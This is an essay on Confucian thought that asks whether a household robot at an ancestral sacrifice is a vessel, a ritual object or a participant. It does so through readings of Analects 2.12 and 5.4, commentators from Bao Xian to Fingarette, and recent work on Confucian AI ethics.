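# Robots as vessels, ritual objects or ritual participants in Confucian thought

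## The question and the Confucian terms it uses

Confucianism is a Chinese tradition of ethics, politics and ritual that goes back to Confucius, a teacher whose traditional dates are 551–479 BCE. Its early texts discuss ceremonies at length, especially sacrifices for ancestors, along with the objects and people they require: dishes for the offerings, a wooden tablet for the ancestor's spirit, figures to go into a grave, and relatives who bow in the right order. Each of these has its own rules of treatment. A few philosophers have recently asked how the tradition should regard robots, and the answer depends largely on which of these categories a robot belongs to.

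Sparrow and Zhang (2025), who write about digital imitations of the dead, explain that in various periods nobles or commoners had a duty to keep an ancestral shrine (*zongci* 宗祠), at home or in the communal graveyard. Proper respect for ancestors was essential to filial piety, the virtue of a good son or daughter. Suppose a family has a humanoid robot in its ancestral hall on the day of a sacrifice. The robot carries in the tables, then stands by the altar, holds out the wine at the right moment and bows when the family bows. A grandson regards it as equipment, like the tables. An aunt scolds anyone who leans on it, as she would if they leaned on the altar. The youngest child includes it when she counts who came. The three relatives see the robot as a piece of equipment, a revered object and a participant, and each would treat it differently after the rite.

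The family is invented, but household robots and Confucian ceremonies both exist. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a first batch of 100 household humanoids in home testing. One of them fetched bread, heated chicken and served breakfast in under eight minutes in a model apartment in Wuhan. *山东济宁举行祭孔大典 纪念孔子诞辰2577周年* (张 and 翟, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua, describes the September 2026 memorial rite for Confucius in Qufu, his home town, where 64 dancers performed in eight rows of eight. That year, the organisers of the rite's online version added a feature that lets people talk with an AI about Confucian learning.

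A robot has taken Buddhist vows. *종교는 AI를 어디까지 허용할 것인가?* (정, 2026), a Korean opinion piece on how much AI religions should allow, describes the ceremony on 6 May 2026 at Jogyesa, a temple in Seoul. A humanoid 130 centimetres tall, wearing monastic robes and with its palms together, stood before a senior monk and answered that it would take refuge in the Buddha's teaching. According to The Straits Times' *As South Korean Buddhism woos Gen Z, how hip is too hip?* (2026), the Jogye Order, the Buddhist order behind the robot monk, uses it and electronic music to make Buddhism more approachable. The ceremony doesn't show what role a robot could have in a Confucian rite, and a robot that draws a crowd may be included in a ceremony for publicity.

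The ancient ritual texts do not discuss robots, so Confucius and his early followers left no ruling on how to classify them. Old Chinese books contain tales of craftsmen who built astonishing mechanical works (The World of Chinese, 2025), but these tales do not set rules for how to treat a machine at a sacrifice. Anyone who places a robot in one of the ancient categories is therefore making an inference. The modern literature is small and recent. Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, sorts current Confucian work on AI ethics into four lines of discussion and cites seventeen publications across them, the oldest from 2019. Loi (2026), in *Are AI Robots Human?*, cites a 2018 article on Confucian robot ethics, and there is little earlier work. Even less has been written on ritual in particular. Wong, in *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*, criticizes writers who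 brought Confucian values to technology for paying too little attention to rites, which are central to Confucian ethics.

### Thinkers and texts

Besides Confucius, two later thinkers come up often. Mencius (traditionally dated 372–289 BCE) held that humaneness grows out of the compassion people feel at another's distress. Xunzi put more weight on training people through ritual and the study of the classics. His dates are uncertain, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts his birth around 310 BCE and his death some time after 238 BCE.

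The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confucius (551—479 B.C.E.)* points out that everything known about Confucius comes from texts written a few decades to several centuries after him. Most readers begin with the *Analects* (*Lunyu* 論語), twenty chapters of short sayings and dialogues. Scholars cite it by chapter and passage, so 3.26 means the twenty-sixth passage of the third chapter. The historian Ban Gu (39–92 CE) reported that Confucius's disciples and their successors compiled it, which would make it the oldest layer of his teaching, but that account is now in some doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confucius* describes an influential 1986 article by the classicist Zhu Weizheng, who found no explicit reference to the *Analects*, and no quotation attributed to it, from before the second century BCE. Three versions excavated since 1973 all date from the mid-first century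 BCE, some four hundred years after Confucius died.

The *Book of Rites* (*Liji* 禮記, which some translators call the *Records of Ritual*) is an anthology that scholars of the Han dynasty (202 BCE–220 CE) compiled from material of several periods. It contains many more sayings of Confucius and much of the detailed instruction about sacrifice and mourning that the *Analects* lacks. The *Zuo Commentary* (*Zuozhuan* 左傳) is a narrative history attached to the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, the chronicle of Confucius's home state of Lu. Most scholars date the *Commentary* to the fourth century BCE. Its entry for 500 BCE includes an account of Confucius assisting his ruler with the ceremonies for a visiting dignitary.

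These differences affect how much a passage can prove. A rule in the *Book of Rites* may record what later editors thought proper rather than what people did in Confucius's lifetime. But if Zhu and the historians who followed him are right, a saying in the *Book of Rites* is not weaker evidence than one in the *Analects* merely because of the book it appears in. The word "Confucian" is also imprecise, because it usually translates *Ru* 儒, a term older than Confucius for specialists in ritual and music. A list of ritual kinds that draws on all these books is a composite that no early author is known to have written.

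### The basic vocabulary

A vessel (*qi* 器) is a container, utensil or tool made for a set use, such as a dish that holds grain at a sacrifice. Such dishes appear in a story from the *Han Feizi*, a philosophical collection of the third century BCE. Confucius, at court, receives a peach and some millet to scrub it with. He eats the millet first, and the attendants laugh. He explains that millet is the most valued offering to the former kings, and that he dares not rank a peach above what fills the vessels in the ancestral shrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may have told this story to mock his fussiness. Even so, the story clearly shows that millet's rank in the rite has nothing to do with its use at the table.

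The exemplary person (*junzi* 君子; many translators write "gentleman") is the Confucian ideal of a person with a cultivated moral character, whose conduct moves others to improve. In the *Analects*, Confucius compares this effect to wind bending grass (12.19). He also says that the exemplary person is not a vessel (2.12), but he calls one of his disciples a sacrificial vessel (5.4).

Wong explains that rite or ritual (*li* 禮) includes sacrifices, burials and mourning, but also clothes, posture and the reception of visitors, always taking into account the relationships between the people involved. In *Analects* 10.3, Confucius receives a guest on his lord's behalf. He quickens his steps, salutes to the left or right as position requires, keeps his robes in order, and afterwards reports that the guest is no longer looking back. Wong borrows the philosopher Chenyang Li's comparison of ritual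 to a "cultural grammar", a shared set of forms through which people can understand what others mean by their behaviour. Wong adds that performing a ritual successfully takes some improvisation because no two occasions match, even though the details can look absurdly rigid.

Humaneness (*ren* 仁) is the central virtue, and it shows in how one treats others. Confucius describes it as care for others (12.22) and, more concretely, as treating people in the street like important guests (12.2). He also ties it to ritual, telling his disciple Yan Yuan that it consists in overcoming oneself and returning to the rites (12.1).

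Reverence (*jing* 敬) is the serious, attentive respect that a rite is supposed to express. Confucius says that he cannot bear to see ritual without it (3.26), and in the *Book of Rites* he prefers too much reverence to too much ritual. Earlier discussions had often explained sacrifice as a trade of offerings for benefits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Confucius and his disciples shifted the emphasis to the performer's state of mind. That emphasis matters when judging a robot that performs every gesture correctly.

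Several different Chinese words look alike in romanised spelling. *Qi* 器, vessel, sounds the same in modern Mandarin as *qi* 氣, the vital breath or "pneuma" that later Confucians made half of their account of the cosmos. The state of Qi 齊 is a third word. Without tone marks, *jiqi* can stand for both 祭器, a sacrificial implement, and 機器, a machine. The Chinese word for robot is *jiqi ren* 機器人, "machine" plus "human", where *ren* 人 is the ordinary word for a person and not the virtue of humaneness. The word therefore contains the characters for both vessel and human being. Loi argues that the name does not make a robot a human being and implies only that it resembles one. Similarly, the character for vessel is there because of how Chinese speakers name machines, and its presence does not determine how a family should treat a robot.

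### Respect for a thing and concern for its interests

The claim that a nephew wrongs the robot by leaning on it is much stronger than the claim that he must not lean on it, though the two are easy to confuse when the aunt scolds him. Something has interests if things can go well or badly for it, and it has a right if it holds a claim that others must honour. A duty to handle an object with care does not require the object to have interests, rights or a mind.

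Two passages in the *Analects* help separate a thing's place in ritual from its interests, although Confucius was making other points in both. When a friend gave him a present, he did not bow, even for a carriage and horses, unless the present was dried meat (10.15). Dried meat mattered because of its connection to sacrifice. It has no interests, yet he bowed for it and not for the horses, which plainly do have interests. In the other passage, the disciple Zigong wanted to replace the sheep in a seasonal sacrifice with another animal, and Confucius answered that Zigong cared about the sheep while he cared about the ritual (3.17). Having a secure place in the rite did not make the sheep any better off.

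Concern can also come without reverence. In *Analects* 2.7 Confucius complains that people think themselves good children because they feed their parents, when they also feed their dogs and horses. He finds that such care lacks reverence.

One reason to show respect to an object that cannot notice it is that the respect is meant for someone else. 张 and 翟 report that guests at Qufu in 2026 straightened their clothes and bowed towards a statue of Confucius, which they could do without supposing that the statue noticed. A worshipper who believes that an ancestor's spirit comes to the offerings attributes a mind to the ancestor, not to the ritual objects. Another reason is that the rite trains the feelings of the people who perform it and maintains their ties. Xunzi goes furthest here. Seiwert (2025) reads him as treating sacrificial rites as part of civilised tradition rather than as a service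 to gods or spirits. If this reading is right, a leading early Confucian could insist on the full ceremony without believing that anyone was there to receive it.

What people revere in a rite may still have interests, as parents and guests do. A family's bowing to a robot or storing it in a cupboard does not show whether the robot has a mind. Answering that question would require evidence about how the machine works.

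### The kinds a robot might fit

Six kinds cover most of what appears in the early rites and could plausibly have room for a robot.

| Kind | Chinese term | What it is | How the robot in the hall would fit (a modern inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tool | *qi* 器 | A container, utensil or tool with a set use | It carries the tables and sweeps up afterwards |
| Sacrificial implement | *jiqi* 祭器 | A vessel that a household reserves for offerings to ancestors or spirits | The family keeps it for presenting the wine and uses it for nothing else |
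| Seat of a spirit | *zhu* 主, *shenzhu* 神主 | An inscribed wooden tablet where the ancestor's spirit rests during sacrifice | The family makes its offerings to the ancestor before it |
| Human likeness for the grave | *yong* 俑 | A figure that mourners bury with the dead | It has a human form, and the family means it to accompany a dead person |
| Impersonator | *shi* 尸 | A living person who receives the offerings in place of the dead | It sits in the grandfather's place and accepts the food and drink |
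| Participant | no single term | A person who performs the rite and has a role in it | It bows as a member of the group, with duties of its own |

The tomb figure looks most like a robot, and The World of Chinese calls *yong* the ancient term nearest to "humanoid robot". In most of these kinds, though, what the object is for and what the family does with it matter more than its appearance. A tablet looks nothing like an ancestor, and an impersonator need only be a living person in the right seat. A robot is hard to classify by use because the same machine could carry tables and also stand in for the grandfather. People manufacture it, as they do tools, implements, tablets and tomb figures, but it can also move and answer as an impersonator or a celebrant does.

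## "The exemplary person is not a vessel"

The grandson who regards the family's robot as equipment could cite *Analects* 2.12, where Confucius says *junzi bu qi* 君子不器, "the exemplary person is not a vessel". He might argue that a robot is plainly a tool, so it can't be anything like an exemplary person and shouldn't bow beside people who are trying to become one.

The passage is four characters long. Chinese Text Project's *Wei Zheng*, an online edition of the chapter, includes the translation by James Legge, a nineteenth-century missionary: "The accomplished scholar is not a utensil." Other translators write "tool" or "implement". Confucius makes the statement unprompted and gives no reason for it. In the previous passage, he says that someone who goes over old knowledge and keeps gaining new may teach others. In the next, he tells his disciple Zigong that the exemplary person acts first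 and speaks afterwards.

*Bu* normally negates a verb or an adjective, so *qi* here means something like "act as a vessel" or "be vessel-like". Confucius is therefore making a comparison, but he doesn't say which feature of vessels he has in mind. Commentators have proposed several, and a robot shares some of them more clearly than others.

### Vessels as a measure of people

Elsewhere in the *Analects*, Confucius uses the same word about people without suggesting that they are objects. In 3.22 he says that the *qi* of Guan Zhong was small. Guan Zhong was the chief minister who, in the seventh century BCE, made the ruler of the state of Qi the most powerful lord of his day. Someone asks whether "small" means that Guan Zhong was frugal. Confucius says no, because Guan Zhong kept a separate official for every task. The questioner then asks whether he understood ritual. Confucius again says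 no, because Guan Zhong put up a screen at his gate and a stand for drinking cups, both reserved for rulers.

Translators usually render *qi* in 3.22 as "capacity", meaning how much a vessel can hold rather than competence. A very able man could therefore still have a small *qi*. Confucius credits Guan Zhong with enormous services to the people (14.17), but in 3.22 Guan Zhong's small *qi* shows in his extravagance and in his taking honours he wasn't entitled to.

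In *Analects* 13.25, "vessel" is a verb. Confucius says that the exemplary person is easy to work for and hard to please. Nobody can please him by improper means, but when he employs people he "vessels" them, giving each the work that suits their capacity. The petty person, his usual opposite in the book, is easy to please but hard to work for, because he expects everyone who serves him to be good at everything.

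The word "vessel" is hard to read as contemptuous, because in Analects 13.25 Confucius praises the exemplary person for treating other people as vessels. To be a vessel is to be good for something in particular, and an employer who demands more is at fault.

### One use or many

Most explanations of 2.12 start from the fact that a vessel has one use. Bao Xian, a first-century CE scholar whose notes survive in a later collection, wrote that each vessel fully serves its own use, whereas the exemplary person can turn to anything. Zhu Xi (1130–1200), whose commentary later became required study for the imperial examinations, agreed and traced this breadth to virtue. He wrote that vessels suit their separate uses and cannot replace one another, while a person of complete virtue has the whole substance of virtue within and so can act well in any direction, beyond any one talent or art. 5000yan's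 *The Junzi Is Not a Vessel*, a popular explanation, gives the example of a boat and a cart, since a boat travels only on water and a cart only on land.

*Analects* 9.6 counts against reading this as praise of versatility. A high official, impressed by how many things Confucius can do, asks Zigong whether the master is a sage. Sun (2026), in *Annotations and Translations of "Lunyu Jizhu" (9) (Part 2)*, explains that these abilities range from fishing and shooting birds to ritual and music. When Confucius hears of the conversation, he says that he picked up many menial skills because he came from a humble background, and that the exemplary person does not need many. Wu and Yu (2019), in *“君子不器”的课程论阐释及传承延续*, a study of the saying as an educational goal, suggest that he worried his students might come to admire skill and neglect character.

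Until recently, counting uses would have distinguished people from machines well enough, since a welding arm welds and a rice cooker cooks rice. That no longer works, and the clearest evidence comes from a test of language models, the general-purpose systems that people use for writing and programming. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gave these models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a given melody on a toy piano, finding a checkmate and moving the piece, adding a number on an abacus, carrying a box to a shelf and watering every plant in a room. For each task, a model had five practice runs and was then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. It kept only the notes and code it had written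 for itself during practice.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, including every attempt at the piano, the abacus and the task of fitting a part onto a moving cart. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together got five dishes into the rack. No model ended an attempt at the laundry task with any laundry in the washing machine.

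Robot tasks are easier in simulated rooms than in real ones. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot-control systems, reports that on one benchmark with real robots, the top language model completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each success takes around half an hour and $115 of computation. But language models now rank first and second in Playground's overall index, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. As recently as July 2026, Anthropic found that general models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly.

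So a machine without any one set use now outperforms the specialised ones, and Bao Xian's description of a vessel doesn't fit it. The grandson might object that it can't do the laundry, but no human being can do everything either. When the disciple Fan Chi asked for lessons in farming, Confucius told him that an old farmer would know better (13.4). The exemplary person also employs people according to their abilities (13.25), so he would presumably give a humanoid the tasks it does well, such as playing the piano, and do those it does badly, such as loading the dishwasher, himself.

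The grandson has a better reply, which is that a penknife with forty blades is still a tool because somebody else decides which blade to open. This seems right, but it abandons the argument from breadth. The penknife is a tool because it can't decide how it is used, however many blades it has.

Liu Zongzhou (1578–1645), a philosopher of the late Ming dynasty, also found breadth insufficient, but for a different reason. His comment on 2.12, which appears with notes in Hara's *劉宗周『論語學案』卷一［爲政篇二］訳注（３）*, begins with a famous juggler and a craftsman hewing wood, then moves up to the legendary sage kings Yao and Shun governing the whole world. Liu says all of this is vessel. The exemplary person, he suggests, embodies all of heaven and earth and runs a single thread through it. By this standard, the sixty-one successes with abacuses and flowerpots also count as vessel.

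### Who decides what it is for

A vessel serves purposes that other people set. In *The Religion of China*, the sociologist Max Weber accordingly took 2.12 to mean that the cultivated man was an end in himself, not just a means to some useful purpose. This reading is attractive, but it sounds more like modern European ethics than like Confucius, who had no objection to usefulness. He wanted a ruler to employ him and promised results within a year (13.10).

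Confucius did object to serving without limit. The exemplary person of 13.25 works with others but won't accept being pleased in the wrong way. In 11.24 Confucius says that a great minister serves his lord according to the Way, meaning the right course of life and government, and stops when he cannot. Two of his own disciples fall short of that standard, and he calls them *juchen* 具臣, ministers who merely fill a post (*ju* can also mean an implement). When asks whether such men will do whatever their master wants, Confucius answers that they would not go along with killing a father or a ruler, so even they refuse to serve some ends.

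In the humanoid test, the firm set the goals and defined success. The model worked out the means, including the move in the chess task, but nobody asked it whether the plants should be watered. People test machines this way, but that doesn't show that a machine must always work this way. Language models already decline some requests. A robot running on one might refuse to carry poisoned wine to the altar, which looks rather like the refusal Confucius expected of his two disciples.

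The disciples got their standards from parents, teachers and rites, so the objection that the robot refuses only because a company trained it to is weaker than it looks. The harder question is whether the robot holds the standard as its own, so that it could notice a case its trainers had missed and act on it even to its own disadvantage. A single refusal does not settle that question.

*An Ethical Analysis of the Role of “Jun Zi Bu Qi”*, a recent Chinese interpretation by Li Xiangxiang, shifts attention from ends to roles. Li criticises two older approaches. Scholars who focus on the vessel conclude that the exemplary person should be good at more than one thing, and those who focus on the exemplary person turn the line into a general remark about virtue. For Li, a vessel passively fills whatever role society assigns it, while the exemplary person works out what relationship and situation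 he is in, recognises which role is his, and voluntarily takes up its responsibilities. He can therefore act fittingly in any situation, and this breadth comes from good judgement.

This reading fits the story of Guan Zhong, although applying it there is an inference. Guan Zhong was a minister with talent and initiative, but he misjudged his role and furnished his house as a ruler would.

On Li's account, most of what a household robot does is vessel work, because the family or the manufacturer assigned its role when they set it up. But if a great-uncle arrives late on the day of the sacrifice, the robot could, unlike a bronze cup, identify him as senior to the man holding the cup and step back so that the order can change. If it only looked him up in a list of relatives that the family had entered, it would still be carrying out an assigned role. If it worked out his seniority from how people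 greeted one another, it would have recognised a role in at least a thin sense. Li also requires the exemplary person to shoulder the role, however, and stepping back doesn't show that the robot would regard a mistake as its own.

### Technique and the Way

A well-known pairing in a philosophical appendix to the *Book of Changes*, an ancient divination manual, distinguishes the Way, which is above physical form, from *qi*, which is below it. Later readers used this pairing to interpret 2.12. China Youth Daily's *A Gentleman Is Not an Implement* (2026), a short bilingual explanation on the newspaper's front page, gives it as the second of the passage's two meanings, after breadth. On this reading, the exemplary person does not stop at a skill such as making implements but tries to grasp the principles behind things. In support, the newspaper quotes the disciple Zixia, who says that craftsmen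 stay in their workshops to finish their work, while the exemplary person studies in order to reach the Way (19.7). Zixia's comparison is slightly different from Confucius's, since Confucius contrasted the exemplary person with a vessel rather than with the craftsmen who make it.

Whether a robot can reach the Way depends on what reaching it means. If it means knowing general principles, a language model is not obviously worse at it than a student, since it can explain the mechanics of pouring and summarise Mencius on compassion. The newspaper's modern application is that people should keep the big picture in mind and not only their own duties, which would be a strange way to distinguish human beings from machines.

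If reaching the Way means a long change in the person, the gap is much wider. In *Analects* 2.4 Confucius says that he set his mind on learning at fifteen, stood firm at thirty, and could follow his heart's desire without overstepping what was right only at seventy. A robot tuned never to overstep might behave like the seventy-year-old from its first day, but it would not have gone through the fifty-five years in between. For Confucius, a person comes to want what is right through those years, so they are more than a slow way of producing correct behaviour.

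The humanoid test included a little learning. Each model practised five times and wrote notes for itself, some of which evidently helped. But every scored attempt began from a fresh copy of the same notes, so the model could not learn from one attempt to the next. The testers chose this to make the runs comparable, and other systems do keep their memories. Still, it shows how different a machine's practice can be from the life of a person such as Confucius, who could not return to an earlier state and start again.

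Wu and Yu also argue that a person must first be a vessel to become "not a vessel". They connect this with *Analects* 19.12, where the disciple Ziyou complains that Zixia's pupils are fine at sprinkling and sweeping floors, answering callers, and coming forward and withdrawing, but that these are only branches without the root. Zixia replies that teaching has an order, just as plants differ in kind. On Wu and Yu's interpretation, pupils discover principles by sweeping and answering the door, rather than through separate lectures.

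Sweeping, answering callers and moving in and out of a room on cue are roughly what a household robot would do. The robot could do all of this better than Zixia's pupils, and Ziyou's complaint would apply to it even more strongly. Zixia justified the sweeping by what it led to. Wu and Yu quote Zhu Xi's explanation that the disciple whom Confucius called a sacrificial vessel (5.4) had got no further because he hadn't put in enough work and his natural endowment was uneven to begin with. For Zhu Xi, then, being a vessel could be a stage at which someone's development had stopped. To apply this to a robot, one would have to show that it is developing in this way at all.

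### Whether "Confucian AI" is a contradiction

Seok turns the grandson's thought into a philosophical argument. He describes the vessel of 2.12 as a limited tool for delivering the appearance of virtue. He argues that Confucian virtue isn't a programmed or mechanically installed rule, whereas AI is a mechanical system of computation. A "virtue machine" would therefore be a vessel, and Seok says many Confucian scholars consider the phrase "Confucian AI" an oxymoron. Drawing on the philosophers Roger Ames and Sor-hoon Tan, he adds that people cultivate virtues such as humaneness by being somebody's daughter, neighbour or friend, and that a program that processes requests from anybody doesn't have such relationships.

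Seok does not accept the conclusion. He thinks the argument has force against one way of building a moral machine, in which engineers write general rules for the machine to apply. The novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are the standard example. Rules conflict, and they handle exceptions badly. Seok proposes working from the bottom up. Developers would give a system a role, such as companion or adviser to a particular person, and let it learn the duties of that role by dealing with that person. He complains that today's chatbots treat their users generically and anonymously. A Confucian system would learn about its particular user, and could over time develop dispositions suited to the relationship.

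This is sensible advice to designers, and it answers part of the original worry. Current language models learn most of their behaviour from examples and feedback, and developers don't write them as lists of moral rules, so "rule-follower" was already out of date as a general description of AI.

The reply is less successful against the charge of contradiction itself. Seok notes that he uses "Confucian AI" both for a system that exemplifies the virtues and for an approach to developing ethical AI. The charge concerns the system, but most of his defence concerns the approach. In his conclusion he calls Confucian AI "a particular form of ethical thinking", which people can practise without any machine being virtuous.

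Roles raise another difficulty. Seok quotes a 2020 article in which Zhu and colleagues describe a morally competent robot as one that acts well in the responsibilities that go with the roles "assigned to the robot". On Li Xiangxiang's reading of 2.12, filling an assigned role is what a vessel does. Seok could answer that children don't choose to be sons and daughters either, and that they make the role their own by learning to live it. That is a good answer, but it depends on whether a machine can make a role its own. Seok leaves that open, and ends by asking whether a machine could learn the emotional disposition and inner dedication of the Confucian heart-mind, the faculty that both thinks and feels.

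### A maxim for training machines

Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, uses the saying in the opposite direction. She surveys Chinese approaches to AI ethics, beginning with official documents, and picks out the call for AI to promote "human–computer harmony and friendliness" in ethical norms that a government expert committee issued in 2021. Confucian harmony is demanding. Di Toro quotes *Analects* 13.23, where the exemplary person harmonises with others without conforming to them, while the petty person conforms without harmonising.

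She argues that for humans and machines to live in this kind of harmony, both would need to take the exemplary person as a model. Since the exemplary person is full of moral concern and is not a tool, AI should also receive some kind of moral instruction. The grandson says the robot can't be exemplary because it is a tool, whereas Di Toro says we should train it as something more than a tool if we want it to be good company.

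She limits this claim in her conclusion, where she says that if AI is to become a moral model for humans, and so gain the status of a moral agent, its trainers should remember that the exemplary person is not a tool. She takes the saying to express the wholeness of an ethical being, whose actions are never separate from morality and whom others cannot use as a mere instrument. Such a person develops through laborious learning that involves body and mind, thought and emotion. She ends the article by asking whether AI could develop in this way.

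Her doubts centre on feeling. She mentions the philosopher Gan Chunsong, who considers joy and frustration a fundamental part of learning, and asks whether anyone could instil empathy in a being that feels nothing. She also asks whether there can be virtues without a body. This second doubt applies less directly to a humanoid than to a chatbot, because a humanoid has a body. But in the Chinese tradition she describes, the heart-mind is the seat of emotions and desires as well as thought, and motors and cameras don't obviously provide emotions or desires.

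The norms in the documents she begins with also pose a problem for her proposal, because they call for controllability as well as harmony and friendliness, and they make humans ultimately responsible. If 13.23 sets the standard, these demands conflict. A partner who harmonises without conforming must sometimes disagree, but a fully controllable machine can disagree only as far as its controllers allow. A government has good reasons to want controllable machines, because no one can yet reliably verify what an AI system values. But it is then asking for a well-behaved tool, and "friendliness" overstates what that is, even though 13.25 treats being a tool as respectable.

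### Falling short of the ideal

Suppose that all the doubts are justified, and that no present robot chooses its own ends, cultivates itself or takes up a role in Li's full sense. Then no present robot is an exemplary person. But the grandson would be wrong to conclude that the robot is therefore a vessel. "No exemplary person is a vessel" implies that no vessel is an exemplary person, while leaving open that some things are neither. Similarly, no cat is a dog, but an animal that is not a cat may be a horse.

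In the *Analects*, Confucius says that he has no hope of meeting a sage and would be content to meet an exemplary person (7.26), which suggests that there were few of them. He also says that he has not yet managed to live as one himself (7.33). The grandson's mistaken reasoning would make vessels of Confucius and nearly everyone he taught, as well as the sheep at the seasonal sacrifice and the youngest child in the ancestral hall.

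Reading the saying as a remark about human beings in general does not repair the argument. Buddhist Text Translation Society's *Proper Dharma Seal I*, a modern Buddhist commentary, reads it this way. After contrasting the exemplary person with a teacup and a rice bowl, the commentator urges that we, as human beings, should be able to take on many different tasks because we are not implements. This is unobjectionable as encouragement, but it no longer distinguishes people from things, because the commentator's reason is versatility, and a machine that plays the piano, waters the plants and does sums on an abacus is fairly versatile too.

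Confucius also applies the word "vessel" to people, so the word alone does not distinguish them from things. A bronze dish is a vessel because someone cast it for a use. A person is a vessel in the sense of 13.25 because he is good at certain work, and he remains a person with parents to mourn and a place in the family's rites. To show that a robot is a vessel in the way a dish is, the grandson would need to discuss how it was made and what the family does with it, rather than how far it falls short of moral perfection.

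Even if someone could show that a robot is a vessel, it would follow from *Analects* 2.12 only that the robot is not exemplary. The robot might still be able to take part in the rites, because they were never only for exemplary people. The youngest child, for example, bows with the others without first having to finish cultivating herself.

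## Confucius calls a disciple a sacrificial vessel

The aunt who scolds anyone for leaning on the family's robot can cite a passage of her own, *Analects* 5.4 (5.3 in some editions). The disciple Zigong asks Confucius what he himself is like, and Confucius calls him a vessel. When Zigong asks which kind, Confucius says a *hulian* 瑚璉, a dish for offerings in the ancestral temple. The aunt could grant that the robot is a vessel and still forbid the leaning, because some vessels are among the most honoured things in the hall.

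### The dish and the disciple

The early commentator Bao Xian, who thought each vessel had one use, wrote that a *hulian* held millet. He said the Xia dynasty called it a *hu* and the Shang called it a *lian*, while the Zhou, under whom Confucius lived, used the names *fu* and *gui*. A chapter of the *Book of Rites* reverses the first two names, giving the Xia four *lian* and the Shang six *hu*. No one now knows for certain what a *hulian* looked like. Many translators call it a jade vessel. Confucius doesn't mention jade, but both characters contain the jade component, and Zhu Xi wrote that these dishes were decorated with jade.

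The vessel's contents matter more than its decoration. Millet ranked highest among the offerings, as in the story of the peach, so Confucius was comparing Zigong to the dish that held the highest offering on the altar. The name he used for the dish was already old.

Confucius thought Zigong would have no trouble in government (6.8) and remarked that he grew rich because his guesses were so often right (11.19). Zigong also liked to rank people, which Confucius said he had no time to do himself (14.29), so it was in character for Zigong to ask where he stood. In the preceding passage, numbered 5.3 in Eno's *The Analects of Confucius* (2015), Confucius exclaims that another disciple, Zijian, is an exemplary person. Zhu Xi supposed that Zigong had heard this and wanted to know about himself. That is plausible, but an editor may simply have put two judgments of disciples side by side.

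### How much of a compliment

Zhu Xi took the answer as limited praise. He concluded that Zigong had not reached the stage of being "not a vessel", but was an honoured one among vessels. The rest of the chapter fits this reading. In 5.8 a nobleman asks whether three other disciples are humane. Confucius says that one could run the military levies of a large state, another could be steward of a city of a thousand households, and the third could receive visitors at court. Each time he adds that he doesn't know whether the man is humane. He is just as measured with Zigong in 5.12. When Zigong says that he does not want to do to others what he would not want them to do to him, Confucius tells him that he has not got that far yet.

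Other readers take the remark as a rebuke. Jiang Xi, a fourth-century CE scholar whose comment survives in a later collection, pointed out that a *hulian* is precious in the temple but of little use to ordinary people. In the same way, he said, Zigong spoke brilliantly at court but might not cope with tedious business. Jiang added that if even the best vessels are so narrow in their use, cheap ones deserve still less esteem. The order of the conversation gives this reading some support, since Confucius at first tells Zigong only that he is a vessel, and Zigong has to ask again to learn that it is a good one.

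Both readings depend on *Analects* 2.12, "The exemplary person is not a vessel". Eno notes that readers often connect the two passages, and that the low view of vessels in 2.12 is in tension with the sacred character of a sacrificial vessel. Nothing in 5.4 itself suggests a low view of vessels. If 2.12 had not survived, most people would probably read the exchange as a simple compliment to a talented man. Limited praise still seems the better reading because it fits how Confucius talks about his other disciples. Reading the exchange as a rebuke depends on a tone of voice that four lines of dialogue can't preserve.

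Neither reading helps the aunt much, because she could say that the robot is valuable equipment, and the grandson could agree and still treat it as equipment.

### Fingarette's holy vessel

The American philosopher Herbert Fingarette gave the exchange a much larger meaning. In his 1966 article *Human Community as Holy Rite*, he tried to explain the "magic power" that he thought Confucius saw in human virtue. He complained that twentieth-century readers had largely ignored the holy in Confucius's teaching. He developed the idea in his book *Confucius: The Secular as Sacred* (1972), whose last chapter is about Zigong and the vessel.

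The argument starts with two people who meet in the street and shake hands. One smiles and puts out a hand, and the other turns, smiles back and raises a hand too, without being ordered or pulled. Fingarette calls this magic, by which he means that a gesture made in the right form and spirit brings about its result without force or trickery. He adds a condition in a passage quoted in *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018). An aerial acrobat must trust his partner completely without thinking about it, and people who shake hands likewise "must have (but not think about) respect and trust". The 2018 paper compares this respect and trust to the axioms of mathematics, which people start from and do not debate.

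Fingarette then extends the example to the rest of social life, where people also greet, promise, ask favours and mourn through forms they have learned and follow voluntarily. He concludes that "the peculiarly human part of our life" is lived in ceremony. Van Norden (2015) quotes this sentence at the start of *Principles, Virtues, or Detachment?*, an essay on a book about manners.

Fingarette thinks a *hulian* is sacred because it is one of the things that make up the ceremony, and that outside the ceremony it is just an expensive pot of grain. People don't revere it for its usefulness, since a kitchen bowl would hold millet just as well, and he doesn't think its beauty makes it sacred either.

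He then applies the same account to Zigong. A person, like a vessel, has dignity through taking part in ceremony, which here includes handshakes and promises as well as sacrifices. A craftsman has to carve and polish a vessel before it can go into the temple, and people have to cultivate themselves, but Fingarette holds that dignity doesn't come from this preparation in either case. Zigong uses a similar image in *Analects* 1.15, where he quotes a line of poetry about cutting, filing, carving and polishing to describe how people improve, and Confucius is delighted with him.

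Fingarette can thus reconcile 5.4 with 2.12. An exemplary person is not like an ordinary tool, which serves some purpose beyond itself. A *hulian* has no purpose outside the ceremony, so Confucius's second answer changes the meaning of his first, and Zigong can remain a vessel without being a mere utensil.

Fingarette's account of the dish is the more convincing half of his argument. Confucius never explains why he chose a *hulian*, so Fingarette is supplying the reason. But his account explains, as the dish's cost and beauty do not, why a family would be upset to find a cousin eating lunch from it, even if he washed it afterwards.

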